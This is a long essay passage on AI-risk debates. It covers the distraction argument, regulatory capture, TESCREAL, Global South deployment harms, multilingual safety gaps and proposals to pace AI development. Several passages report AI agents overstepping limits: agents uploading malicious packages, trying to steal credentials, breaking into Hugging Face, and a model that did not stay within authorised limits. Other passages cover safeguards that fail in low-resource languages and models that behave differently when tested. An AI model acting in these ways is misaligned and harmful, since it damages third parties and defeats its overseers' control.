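*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the habit of treating AI as human, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result concerns public worry, which is different from research funding, legislative time or seats at summits. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave out documented harms.

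Estimates of funding are poor. Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) quotes a guess by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, that people who warn of doom have received perhaps a billion dollars in total. That would be about 4% of what investors put into generative AI in 2023 alone. According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres's *The TESCREAL Bundle* gives a figure of tens of billions, but this counts billionaires' contributions to a family of movements whose members include people who want to build advanced AI as fast as possible.

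Neither number shows what researchers on bias or working conditions would have received otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that AI ethics organisations had continued to receive funding and public interest in the subject had held steady or grown. These organisations' share of total funding could still have shrunk during the AI boom.

The critics' best example of distraction in policy is the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that climate summits also concentrate on warming and leave habitat loss to others. That may be a reasonable way to run a summit, but it implies that present harms came second at Bletchley.

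Other institutions resisted. As *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though a committee there couldn't rule catastrophe out. (The same article argues that a focus on immediate harms also fails to describe what AI may do in the Global South.)

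The balance may have shifted in 2026. In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna (2026) treat a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held on "The Existential Threat of AI" as a step in his "descent into doomerism". In MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, an Argentine news report, Gebru complains that politicians now act on company press releases without asking expert mathematicians what the announced results mean, and that this haste produces badly written laws. So the distraction claim looks weak for public opinion and unresolved for funding. It is more plausible for summits and hearings, because they have a fixed number of seats.

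### Is the fear an advertisement?

In his October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He says technology companies have for years cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and dangerous because the men are so brilliant. Journalists, in his account, ask how likely extinction is and forget to ask where the claim came from. When Hinton told the BBC in September that a chance of extinction above 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable", his interviewer could only express shock.

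Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender's similar view that the warnings belong to a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that "AGI" sounds scientific but can also be a commercial milestone. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

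But the industry didn't invent the fear. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book, and Torres, who used to belong to the movement that spread these ideas, remembers years of struggling to get researchers such as Hinton and Bengio to take superintelligence seriously. Gebru recalls that many people in the field laughed at Elon Musk's warnings about AI. Ball can claim at most that companies later found the idea useful, and not all of them did. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid.

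Two decisions that slowed OpenAI in 2026 offer a better test, because an advertiser shouldn't want to lose sales. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

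Critics reply that by withholding a model as too dangerous, a company also tells investors how capable the model is, and Gebru points out that AI companies are competing fiercely ahead of possible stock-market listings. Any lawyer would also advise a pause after a company's software has broken into someone else's computers. And if the scare leads to rules that rivals can't afford to follow, an established company could recover the cost of the delay many times over.

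All of that is possible, but a theory that counts boasts, warnings, releases and delays all as advertising can't be proved wrong, so it predicts nothing. The details of the incidents also fit it badly. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a library of code that programmers share, and had tried to steal credentials. OpenAI confirmed the incident and called its agents' actions "benign". A company that used fear to sell its products would be unlikely to play this down.

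A narrower version of the advertising claim is still defensible. Companies may talk more freely about dangers that make them look brilliant than about those that make them look careless. If so, the public should discount what companies say both when they stress a danger and when they play one down, and rely on outside investigators.

### Who would write the rules?

Rules made in response to fear of catastrophe can help the companies they are meant to restrain. Suppose every developer must pay $5 million for safety checks before releasing a model. A company with $20 billion in revenue could easily pay, while a start-up with $5 million would close. The larger company would also have lobbyists who could influence what the checks cover.

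LeCun fears centralized control of AI more than a machine takeover. TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will filter the information everyone receives. A few companies could end up with that control even if they meant well. Meta, where he used to work, has a commercial interest in light rules for openly available models.

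In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, a 2026 interview with Amy Goodman, Gebru calls AI companies' warnings of catastrophe "a ploy for regulatory capture" that helps them avoid liability for harm under existing laws. On this view, talk of an unprecedented danger makes those laws look outdated, and the companies then help write their replacements.

Whether safety rules protect incumbents depends on how legislators write them. The California bill that Newsom vetoed applied to the largest models, so its costs would have fallen mainly on the largest developers. Newsom said the bill could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models. A rule like this is a poor way to protect incumbents, but it also does little about a cheap program that unfairly rejects job applicants.

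The charge of distraction can also serve powerful interests. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, dismissing the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. Gebru wants stricter enforcement against companies, whereas Krishnan belongs to a camp that thinks regulation may stifle the industry. President Trump has signed orders limiting state regulation of AI and has preferred a voluntary scheme in which intelligence agencies examine models before release. Large companies may well benefit from weaker state laws, as Gebru would predict, but Trump's stated reason is the race with China, not fear of extinction.

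### The ideology behind the race

Gebru and Torres go further and ask why anyone wants to build AGI. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to transform human beings. Effective altruists try to do the most good possible with their money and careers. Longtermists hold that the value of present actions depends mostly on their effects in the far future.

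According to Jaiswal's summary of their paper, Gebru and Torres trace these movements back through transhumanism to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who tried to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the movements share members, funders, a fixation on intelligence and a belief that AGI will bring either paradise or doom. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by the research institute that Gebru founded, says that the old eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Because of these shared roots and beliefs, Gebru and Torres call people who promise utopia and people who predict extinction "two sides of the same coin". Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) use the same image in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, arguing that both groups assume AI will inevitably become powerful and autonomous.

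Torres gives the clearest account of how such beliefs could make present suffering look small. One longtermist estimate is that 10⁵⁸ people could live in the future, while about 1.3 billion people now live in severe poverty. If an action raised the chance of that future by only one in 10⁴⁰, it would be worth 10¹⁸ lives on average. That is hundreds of millions of times the number of people in poverty, so anyone who trusted this arithmetic would always give helping them a lower priority.

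This is a serious objection to longtermism, but the case for concern about misalignment doesn't depend on longtermism. A 1% chance that everyone alive today will be killed amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Carlsmith's premises are about training, incentives and power, not space colonies or eugenics. Gebru acknowledges that Hinton and Bengio came from outside these movements, but attributes their change of mind to the influence of people within them. Even if she is right, Hinton's and Bengio's arguments could still be correct.

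*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. It argues that nobody observed sustained self-improvement or lethal misalignment between 2023 and 2025, and that the theory of existential risk functions mainly as an ideological distraction. The first point is evidence that the fear is premature, but not evidence about whose purposes the fear serves.

In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes a version of the objection that does not rely on the history of eugenics. He thinks the laboratories' commitment to superintelligence makes them incapable of reform, and he favours outside intervention because some Anthropic employees seem willing to risk mass death for their vision. This version is stronger because it concerns how the companies behave now. It also gives people who fear extinction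 a reason to agree with him about the companies.

### Shared remedies and real trade-offs

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that concern about one danger from AI usually supports concern about others. Economists call two goods complements when buying one makes people want more of the other, as with printers and ink. This description fits several proposed remedies.

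Outside auditors with access to a company's models and records could look both for discrimination and for signs that a model behaves differently during tests. A law requiring companies to report incidents could cover both wrongful arrests and escaped agents. Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent any harm it would have to pay for. After the Hugging Face break-in, Science and Culture reports, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI demanding answers about its security failures. The break-in had harmed a real company, and people worried about extinction wanted those answers too.

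Gebru and Torres also recommend building AI for well-defined purposes, because engineers can't design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Carlsmith considered narrow tools too, but because a system with limited skills is less able to take power. People on either side could therefore support the same limit while rejecting the other side's philosophy.

However, the work needed to address present harms overlaps only partly with the work needed to prevent catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which helps with present harms but might do nothing about a system that seeks power. Auditing a lending program requires records of past loans and people who understand discrimination law, while looking for scheming requires access to the model's internal workings and weeks of trials with agents, so a regulator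 that can afford only one team has to choose. A reporting law that covers only the largest models would also miss much of the software that police forces and welfare offices use.

Liability works only when victims survive to sue and the company survives to pay, so it suits biased hiring much better than a permanent loss of control over AI. People who fear losing control want restrictions before release, and some want to slow AI development, which would burden countries that had little say in the decision.

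The sharpest conflict, which Narayanan and Kapoor described, is over who may have the most capable models. Confining these models to a few laboratories would concentrate control in the way LeCun and Gebru fear. Auditors and courts could limit how those laboratories used their power, but only if they were independent enough to rule against the laboratories.

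## Global South critiques: harms that the safety agenda leaves out

Shared remedies such as audits and liability need auditors, courts and regulators, and many countries can't count on having effective ones. Liz Orembo (2026) builds her critique on this in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. She works for Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and serves on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She wrote in July, after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where the safety session dealt with making national rules compatible. She thinks this was premature because countries had not yet agreed on what safety is.

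Orembo argues that most international work concerns model risk, such as whether a frontier model can deceive people, help someone make a biological weapon or act beyond human control. She calls these concerns legitimate, but says many of the harms people experience across Africa are deployment risks, which depend on the institutions that use a system and the people who have to live with it. Her examples include a digital identity programme that citizens can't meaningfully refuse and an automated welfare system that allows no appeal. A model could pass every frontier safety test and still cause these harms, because the tests don't cover the institution that will use it.

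Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in eight deployments across seven countries and 18 languages. They interviewed 17 developers and experts, and identified institutions and language as two of six factors that shaped how people designed and used the systems.

### How a credit score can exclude someone

Orembo mentions credit-scoring systems that quietly exclude informal workers. In a hypothetical case, a woman who sells vegetables at a market applies for a small loan through an app. The developer trained the scoring model on past borrowers, most of whom had payslips and bank accounts. She has always repaid her debts, but in cash, to suppliers and a savings club. With no record of her income or repayments, the model gives her a low score, and the lender turns her down.

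Orembo says that safety proposals tend to assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and internet access, formal jobs that generate records, and journalists and campaigners who can expose failures. Where these exist, the trader could demand a reason, complain to a regulator or sue, and the lender might have to change the model. Where they don't, she may never learn why she was refused. Even if the developer had published a report admitting that the model works badly for people without formal jobs, it wouldn't help her if nobody could make the lender act on it.

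Of Africa's 54 countries, 36 have data protection laws, but enforcement remains a problem, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites a warning that credit scoring could entrench financial exclusion if it ignores the informal practices that make up much of Africa's economy.

Neither Orembo nor Segun and colleagues estimate how many people such systems have excluded. A bank's loan officer might also have rejected the trader, and a model that used her mobile-phone payments might give her a better chance. Segun and colleagues advise against using these systems even when developers train them on local data, because they think AI is inherently poor at this kind of social prediction. This advice seems too strong for credit, since any lender has to predict repayment somehow. A right to an explanation and an appeal would help whether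 the prediction came from a model or a person.

### Weaker protection in other languages

Researchers call a language "low-resource" if little digitised text in it exists for training AI, however many people speak it. By the industry's own account, developers' safety work has mostly left these languages out. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

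Translating an English test doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In *Can the bot really ‘speak your language’?*, Bhatia and Vashistha (2026) discuss a widely used general-knowledge test that includes a question about the First Amendment to the US constitution. Translated into Bengali, the question is still about American law, but an Indian user is more likely to need an answer about Article 19 of India's constitution.

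*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reviews recent findings and concludes that safeguards weaken sharply in low-resource languages, which include Javanese despite its 83 million speakers. Lucas (2026), in a position paper for a machine-learning conference, describes a system that refuses a harmful request in English but not in Javanese. It also won't help a student who asks in Javanese about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66, though it gives an English speaker a thoughtful answer. Lucas calls this a "Dual Curse" because the system is both more dangerous and less useful in Javanese.

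A much larger experiment complicates this picture. Koyejo (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. The usual measure in such studies is the share of harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards. The trouble is that this mixes up several things. A model may do well in a language simply because it doesn't understand the requests, which is hardly a safeguard. Koyejo used a statistical method, item response theory, that can separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here it separates four quantities:

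- how robust the model is in general, whatever the language
- how hard a particular request is to refuse
- how much difficulty the language causes overall
- how much harder a particular request is to handle safely in a particular language

More than a third of the configurations (22 of 61) were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, so a given model is not necessarily weakest in the least-resourced language. But the gaps specific to one request and one language were largest in the lower-resource languages and for physical harms such as theft and weapons, and an average score could hide these gaps. Koyejo's results are a good reason to test each model separately in each language, which developers have not done for most languages.

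### Antibiotics and insecticides

The mistakes can be dangerous even when nobody is trying to misuse a system. In its account of Rina Chandran's *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (2026), an article for the news site Rest of World, Digital Trends describes two machine translation errors involving Tigrinya, which has more than 10 million speakers, mostly in Ethiopia and Eritrea. One confused smallpox with syphilis, and the other turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Orembo reports that a UN scientific panel on AI also cited the second error.

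These examples probably come from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025), or from closely related research. Nigatu and colleagues built a test set from existing medical data, translated it with a publicly available system for Tigrinya and Amharic, and classified the errors. Errors were most common when a sentence contained medical terms, descriptions of procedures, synonyms or figures of speech, or when the languages ordered their words differently. They then tried rewording the original sentence and translating it through a related language. Neither reduced the clinical risk when the system was poor, so a nurse can't make such a system safe by phrasing things more simply.

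*Error Analysis of Tigrinya*, an older study, gives a rough idea of how common errors are. It compared Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and Lesan, which also supports Tigrinya, on passages from 806 articles about culture, business, politics and science. Abadi's poster on the work reports quality problems in 61.2% of the translations. These problems weren't necessarily dangerous, and current systems may do better. None of these studies counted patients who came to harm, so they establish a hazard in clinics but not how often it injures anyone.

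People may still have good reasons to use a flawed system. Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about their use of large language models in law, education and journalism. Those in the Global South tended to use the models for more ambitious tasks, sometimes in place of lawyers or teachers who weren't available, and were generally positive about the results. Someone with no lawyer has more to gain from a chatbot than someone who wants a second opinion, but is also more exposed to its mistakes because no lawyer will catch them.

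This harm can also affect people who move to richer countries. *Lost in AI mistranslation*, by volunteers and staff at Respond Crisis Translation, says that asylum seekers often have to use machine translation for their documents and then lose their cases because the translations introduced "inconsistencies". Those countries have courts and appeals, but the mistranslation enters the record as the applicant's own words.

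Users of these languages may also pay more for the worse service. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model processes as a unit. The same content takes more tokens in many low-resource languages than in English, according to Schlaepfer's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* (2026). *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), puts the extra cost at up to five times that of equivalent use in English.

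### Existential for whom?

Orembo calls deployment risks "existential" because of the slow violence they do. Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale make the fullest argument for this use of the word in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute from about 2021. They start from disaster research, which distinguishes a hazard from a population's exposure and vulnerability to it. If the hazard is a cyclone, people are exposed if they live in its path, and vulnerable if they have weak houses and no savings. The same cyclone might interrupt business in a rich city for a week but permanently destroy a poor island settlement.

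Singh and Vale argue that most writers on existential risk from AI consider only the hazard, usually a superintelligence. If exposure and vulnerability also determine whether a risk is existential, a less spectacular hazard could qualify for people in the Global South. They claim that the military, economic and environmental risks these people already face are as great and as morally significant as the scenarios that writers such as Bostrom describe.

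Singh and Vale's military example is the use of partly autonomous weapons, mostly by countries in the Global North against people in the Global South. They cite a UN report that forces in Libya attacked retreating fighters with weapons that could find targets after launch. Their economic example is the call-centre industry in countries such as the Philippines. According to press reports they cite, companies used chatbots less than 10% of the time before the Covid pandemic and almost 25% of the time by early 2021. They fear that such automation could threaten people's survival in countries without an adequate safety net.

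I find the account of vulnerability convincing and the claim of equal magnitude unproven. The essay compares no numbers or probabilities to support it. Losing an industry can ruin families for years, but countries have recovered from such losses, and nobody could recover from extinction. Carlsmith's argument also allows for vulnerability, since his 40% for disempowerment is partly an estimate of how well people could resist.

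So Singh and Vale mostly use "existential" in a second sense, to refer to the survival of a particular population. That sense is legitimate, because the destruction of a people is permanent for them even if humanity carries on. But a threat to one community doesn't make a misaligned AI system any less likely to threaten everyone. Such threats do matter when setting priorities, and Singh and Vale think distant scenarios draw attention away from present dangers, a version of the Distraction Argument.

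Singh and Vale also use one of Bostrom's own types of existential risk, "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismal and can't be put right. They propose that a future with safe superintelligence, ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable people should count. Permanent misery of that kind would fit the broad definition of existential risk even if every AI system did what its owners wanted. But they would have to show that people couldn't later reverse it. The same difficulty applies to the argument about gradual disempowerment.

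### Workers, water and data

AI systems also depend on people who rarely benefit much from them. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation covers fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) describes how Bereket Tsegay moderated TikTok videos at the company's hub in Kenya. He spoke Amharic, but his queue contained videos in Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages. His job was to supply the human judgement that the automated system lacked, but the company gave him no way to exercise it. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had complained, and he took it down if many people had reported it.

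TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos from Kenya in the first three months of 2025 and banned over 43,000 accounts, mostly through automated systems. Chamisa doesn't have figures for how many of those decisions were wrong. Jackson Busolo, a Kenyan who posts about politics in Swahili, lost his account that February and got it back on appeal. He never found out why TikTok had removed or restored it. Automated systems can also leave harmful videos up because they fail to recognise them, as with hate speech in Swahili.

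The evidence about natural resources is harder to interpret. At a panel held by Brookings (2025), an American research institute, a Māori speaker accused data centres of draining the Pacific's water and power and called this "computational colonialism", but gave no measurements. Segun and colleagues give figures, but few are specific to AI or Africa. Data centres in the United States directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, up from 21.2 billion in 2014. Africa has only about 2% of the world's data centres, so their local water use is probably a smaller problem so far than the wider effects of energy use on the climate. A large new data centre in a dry region could quickly change that there.

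Discarded hardware already does damage. The world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, and the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra, Ghana, receives an estimated 15,000 tons. Informal recycling exposes millions of African workers to health risks, and only 11 African countries have a national law or policy on electronic waste. Segun and colleagues expect AI to add to this waste as companies replace their chips, but they don't estimate how much of it already comes from AI.

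Critics use "data extraction" to mean that foreign companies collect or hold a country's data on terms its people don't control. Segun and colleagues point to Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and to a $1 billion project in Kenya by Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. Such investment brings computing power the continent badly needs, but it may also leave governments dependent on a supplier subject to another country's laws. China denied allegations made in 2020 that Chinese hackers had taken camera footage from the African Union's headquarters.

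### Which of these harms are misalignment?

A useful test is whether the harm would remain if an AI system did exactly what its developers and users intended.

| Harm | Would it remain? |
|---|---|
| A translator turns antibiotics into insecticides | No |
| A chatbot refuses a dangerous request in English but not in Javanese | No |
| A scoring model rejects traders who would have repaid | Mostly not, if the lender wanted accurate predictions |
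| A lender gives a rejected trader no reason and no appeal | Yes |
| A company asks a moderator to judge languages he doesn't know | Yes |
| Old hardware makes the people who recycle it ill | Yes |
| A weapon kills the people its operators chose | Yes |

The translation error is misalignment in the plain sense that the system isn't doing what anyone intended, but Shah and colleagues would probably call it a mistake, since the system lacks the information it needs about Tigrinya. That suggests ordinary remedies, such as better data, tests by native speakers and a person who checks the medical terms.

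The chatbot that protects people only in English looks more like a case of goal misgeneralisation. Its developers wanted it to refuse dangerous requests in general, but if they trained it mostly in English, it may have learned a rule that fits English requests and only partly carries over to other languages. This should interest people who fear catastrophe, because if good behaviour doesn't transfer between languages, developers have less reason to trust that it will transfer from a test to a situation nobody has tried. Koyejo's results limit this inference, though, because English was the weaker language in more than a third of the configurations.

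Better alignment wouldn't solve the other problems, and it could make some of them worse. Police in Uganda said that facial-recognition cameras had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared that a government with a poor human rights record would misuse the cameras. More accurate cameras would reduce mistaken arrests but would also make protesters easier to find, so whether they are an improvement depends on who controls the police.

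Credit scoring has both kinds of problem. A better model might recognise that the trader repays her debts, but it wouldn't give her a right to appeal, or stop a lender from using a very accurate model to find desperate people who would accept ruinous interest. Orembo's distinction is useful even to someone who thinks misalignment is the greater danger, because it is easy to fix either the model or the institution and think you have fixed both.

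### An African agenda for AI safety

Segun and colleagues don't reject the wider safety agenda. Their definition of AI safety includes existential risk, and they organise African risks under the categories of the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. But they understand some of those categories differently. For example, their discussion of "loss of control" is mainly about armed groups or mercenaries obtaining AI-enabled weapons, rather than systems that people can no longer shut down.

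An index of responsible AI covering 41 African countries found any evidence of work on safety, accuracy and reliability, by governments or other organisations, in only 11 of them (26.8%). Only Kenya had all three of a government framework, government action and work outside government. The data were collected between November 2021 and November 2023, so the index misses later steps such as South Africa's 2024 draft policy framework.

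Their plan has five parts:

1. Base AI policy on human rights, with particular protection for the people most vulnerable to social and economic harm.
2. Establish an African AI Safety Institute to test locally developed models, study risks in the region and advise governments.
3. Teach the public about AI through schools, online courses and campaigns.
4. Build early warning systems for fake content and organised manipulation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages.
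5. Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

The institute would address much of Orembo's complaint, because African researchers could test imported systems where people use them. She also favours a regional body, since few African countries could afford their own. But Segun and colleagues also want the institute to evaluate frontier models, which takes a lot of computing power, and Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) lists further needs, including time, infrastructure and highly specialised staff. The plan for the institute doesn't include a budget. An institute with limited money might do best to start with medical translation or credit, where local knowledge matters most and a useful test needs less computing power.

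The early warning system is the riskiest proposal. It would scan social media, messaging and radio in many languages for deepfakes and inflammatory stories, so that journalists and peacebuilders could respond before violence started. Segun and colleagues warn that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, and a tool that finds incitement in Oromo could also be used to find dissent. The commitment to human rights in the first part of the plan is supposed to prevent such misuse, but it would need to become firm rules about who may use the system and who can inspect its records.

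One of the forum's tasks would be to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African countries. A single hospital in Tigray can't make a foreign company test its translator in Tigrinya, but the African Union's 55 members might be able to if they made such tests a condition of buying the product.

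## Global South critiques: who sets the agenda and who pays for slowing down

The African Union might be able to make a company test its translator in Tigrinya, but the Union's member states would still have little say over which dangers count as safety problems. Several governments complained about this at the Geneva dialogue in July 2026. As Orembo recounts, a delegate from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards, and a South African speaker demanded rules that fit conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister added that concentrating AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about AI's risks.

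The minister's point helps explain why the imbalance lasts. The developer of a new model has the access, computing power and specialists needed to test it before release. Some developers have also voluntarily agreed to give access to the AI safety institutes of a few countries. Other governments mostly depend on what the developers and institutes choose to publish. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) reports that Africa produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine-learning and large language models, and that only one African country belongs to the international network of safety institutes.

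A government outside that network can't easily tell whether the insiders have exaggerated a danger or missed one. In the newspaper The New Times, a senior state attorney at Rwanda's justice ministry gives an example of a danger that people outside Rwanda might miss. The Kinyarwanda word *gukora* ordinarily means "to work", but during the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi people used it as a euphemism for "to kill". Someone who wrote a safety test for Kinyarwanda with only a dictionary would probably treat an incitement to murder as harmless. The attorney also asks who "we" are when experts discuss what "we" must do about AI, and whether the word includes refugees or rural women.

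None of this is evidence about whether misaligned AI is dangerous. A test for deception written by researchers in London may work perfectly well, but people who can't repeat it have less reason to trust the result, especially if it leads to restrictions on them. The division also isn't simply between North and South, since most rich countries don't build frontier models, and even the institutes with access have it only because the companies agreed.

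### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international summits have moved towards the subjects that many Southern governments prefer. Safety dominated the first one, at Bletchley Park in 2023. The fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South. India called it the AI Impact Summit and gave it a Sanskrit theme meaning "welfare for all, happiness for all". *Welfare for all* (2026), an opinion article in The Indian Express, lists needs for the summit to address: 4.5 billion people lack essential healthcare, 739 million adults lack basic literacy, and farmers on small, unproductive plots grow 70% of the world's food. The article also observes that many of the worries of 2023 had been abandoned during the race between the United States and China, so Southern hosts weren't the only reason for the change.

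The New Delhi summit changed what was discussed more than it changed who holds power. Latif (2026), in *What the India AI summit taught us*, reports more than $200 billion in investment pledges and deals. At the same meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund, less than 1.5% of that sum, to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. India imports over 90% of its semiconductor chips, and choosing a summit's theme does not in itself give the host access to unreleased models.

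### Pessimism as a luxury

Some critics argue on development grounds that slowing AI would hurt the people who need it most. Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University in the Netherlands, argues in *The privilege of pessimism* (2025) that the West suffers from "pessimism paralysis", while young people, most of whom live in the Global South, are hopeful about new technology. In an essay for Imminent, a translation company's research centre, she draws on two decades of fieldwork in places such as Brazilian favelas and Indian classrooms. She calls the people she met "rational optimists", who see AI as a new tool against poverty, corruption and joblessness. A *South China Morning Post* column made the same point by calling AI pessimism a luxury. According to Smith's *AI Pessimism is a Luxury the Global South Cannot Afford*, an AI-generated summary of the column, its main claim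 is that countries with urgent needs can't wait for perfect rules.

Hope about AI can be mistaken, so the strongest version of the argument is that cheap expertise helps most where experts are scarce. Hindustan Times' *Emerging economies need to use AI differently* gives the example of a dairy farmer who rarely sees a vet. AI could help her notice a disease early and decide when to pay for a visit, though it can't milk her cow. A farmer near a good veterinary practice would gain much less from the same advice. The risk to jobs may also be smaller in poorer countries. By the article's figures, generative AI could automate about 30% of jobs in advanced economies but only 4.5% to 11% in emerging ones, where far more people do physical work.

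The needs are large. Africa must create 21 million jobs a year to keep up with its population, according to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026). Latif describes a programme that texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers in 13 Indian states in 2025, though that figure doesn't show whether harvests improved. The World Bank suggested in its 2026 *World Development Report* that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

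Suppose a medical tool would prevent 50,000 deaths a year in countries with few doctors, and a slowdown delays it by two years. The delay would lead to 100,000 more deaths. People in countries with plenty of doctors might barely notice the delay, but they would benefit just as much from any protection against a global catastrophe. The objection is therefore partly about fairness, and someone who takes misalignment seriously still has to answer it.

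### Slowing down while staying ahead

The conflict became concrete over one weekend in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His reasons were that AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He warned that within six to 12 months more capable misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

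Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. He didn't ask anyone to stop training models, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he wanted tighter limits on the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and he wrote that any global decision should be made in a way that "protects the lead of the US and its allies".

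Meanwhile, the leaders of the BRICS countries were meeting in New Delhi. The group's 11 members include Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia and Indonesia. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* quotes their declaration that AI presents "immense opportunity" for growth and development, and that wider access to it is essential to a fair future for all countries, especially in the Global South. China's president, Xi Jinping, offered to help set up a BRICS community for open-source AI. Chinese companies already publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with suitable computers can download, run and adapt them, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs on their own servers.

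The two positions partly overlapped. The BRICS declaration also called for safety, reliability and risk reduction, and South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, backed Amodei's call for external checks and government oversight. He advised his audience to "neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly". The two positions differed more sharply over whether a slowdown should preserve the present ranking of countries.

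*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, argues that Amodei hasn't resolved this problem, because he wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. The column uses a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model's inputs are the gap in capability, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The column reports that this outcome disappears when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not when it has fewer chips. On that account, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing would do more good than export controls.

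That point is about incentives in a simplified model, and fewer chips would still slow a real sprint. The model also has only two players, so it leaves out countries such as Kenya and Bangladesh, which aren't racing but could lose access to AI because of measures aimed at a rival.

Amodei's position as head of Anthropic makes the proposal harder to accept. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). These partly address Karpf's concern, but they do less for people abroad, who have no vote on another country's laws.

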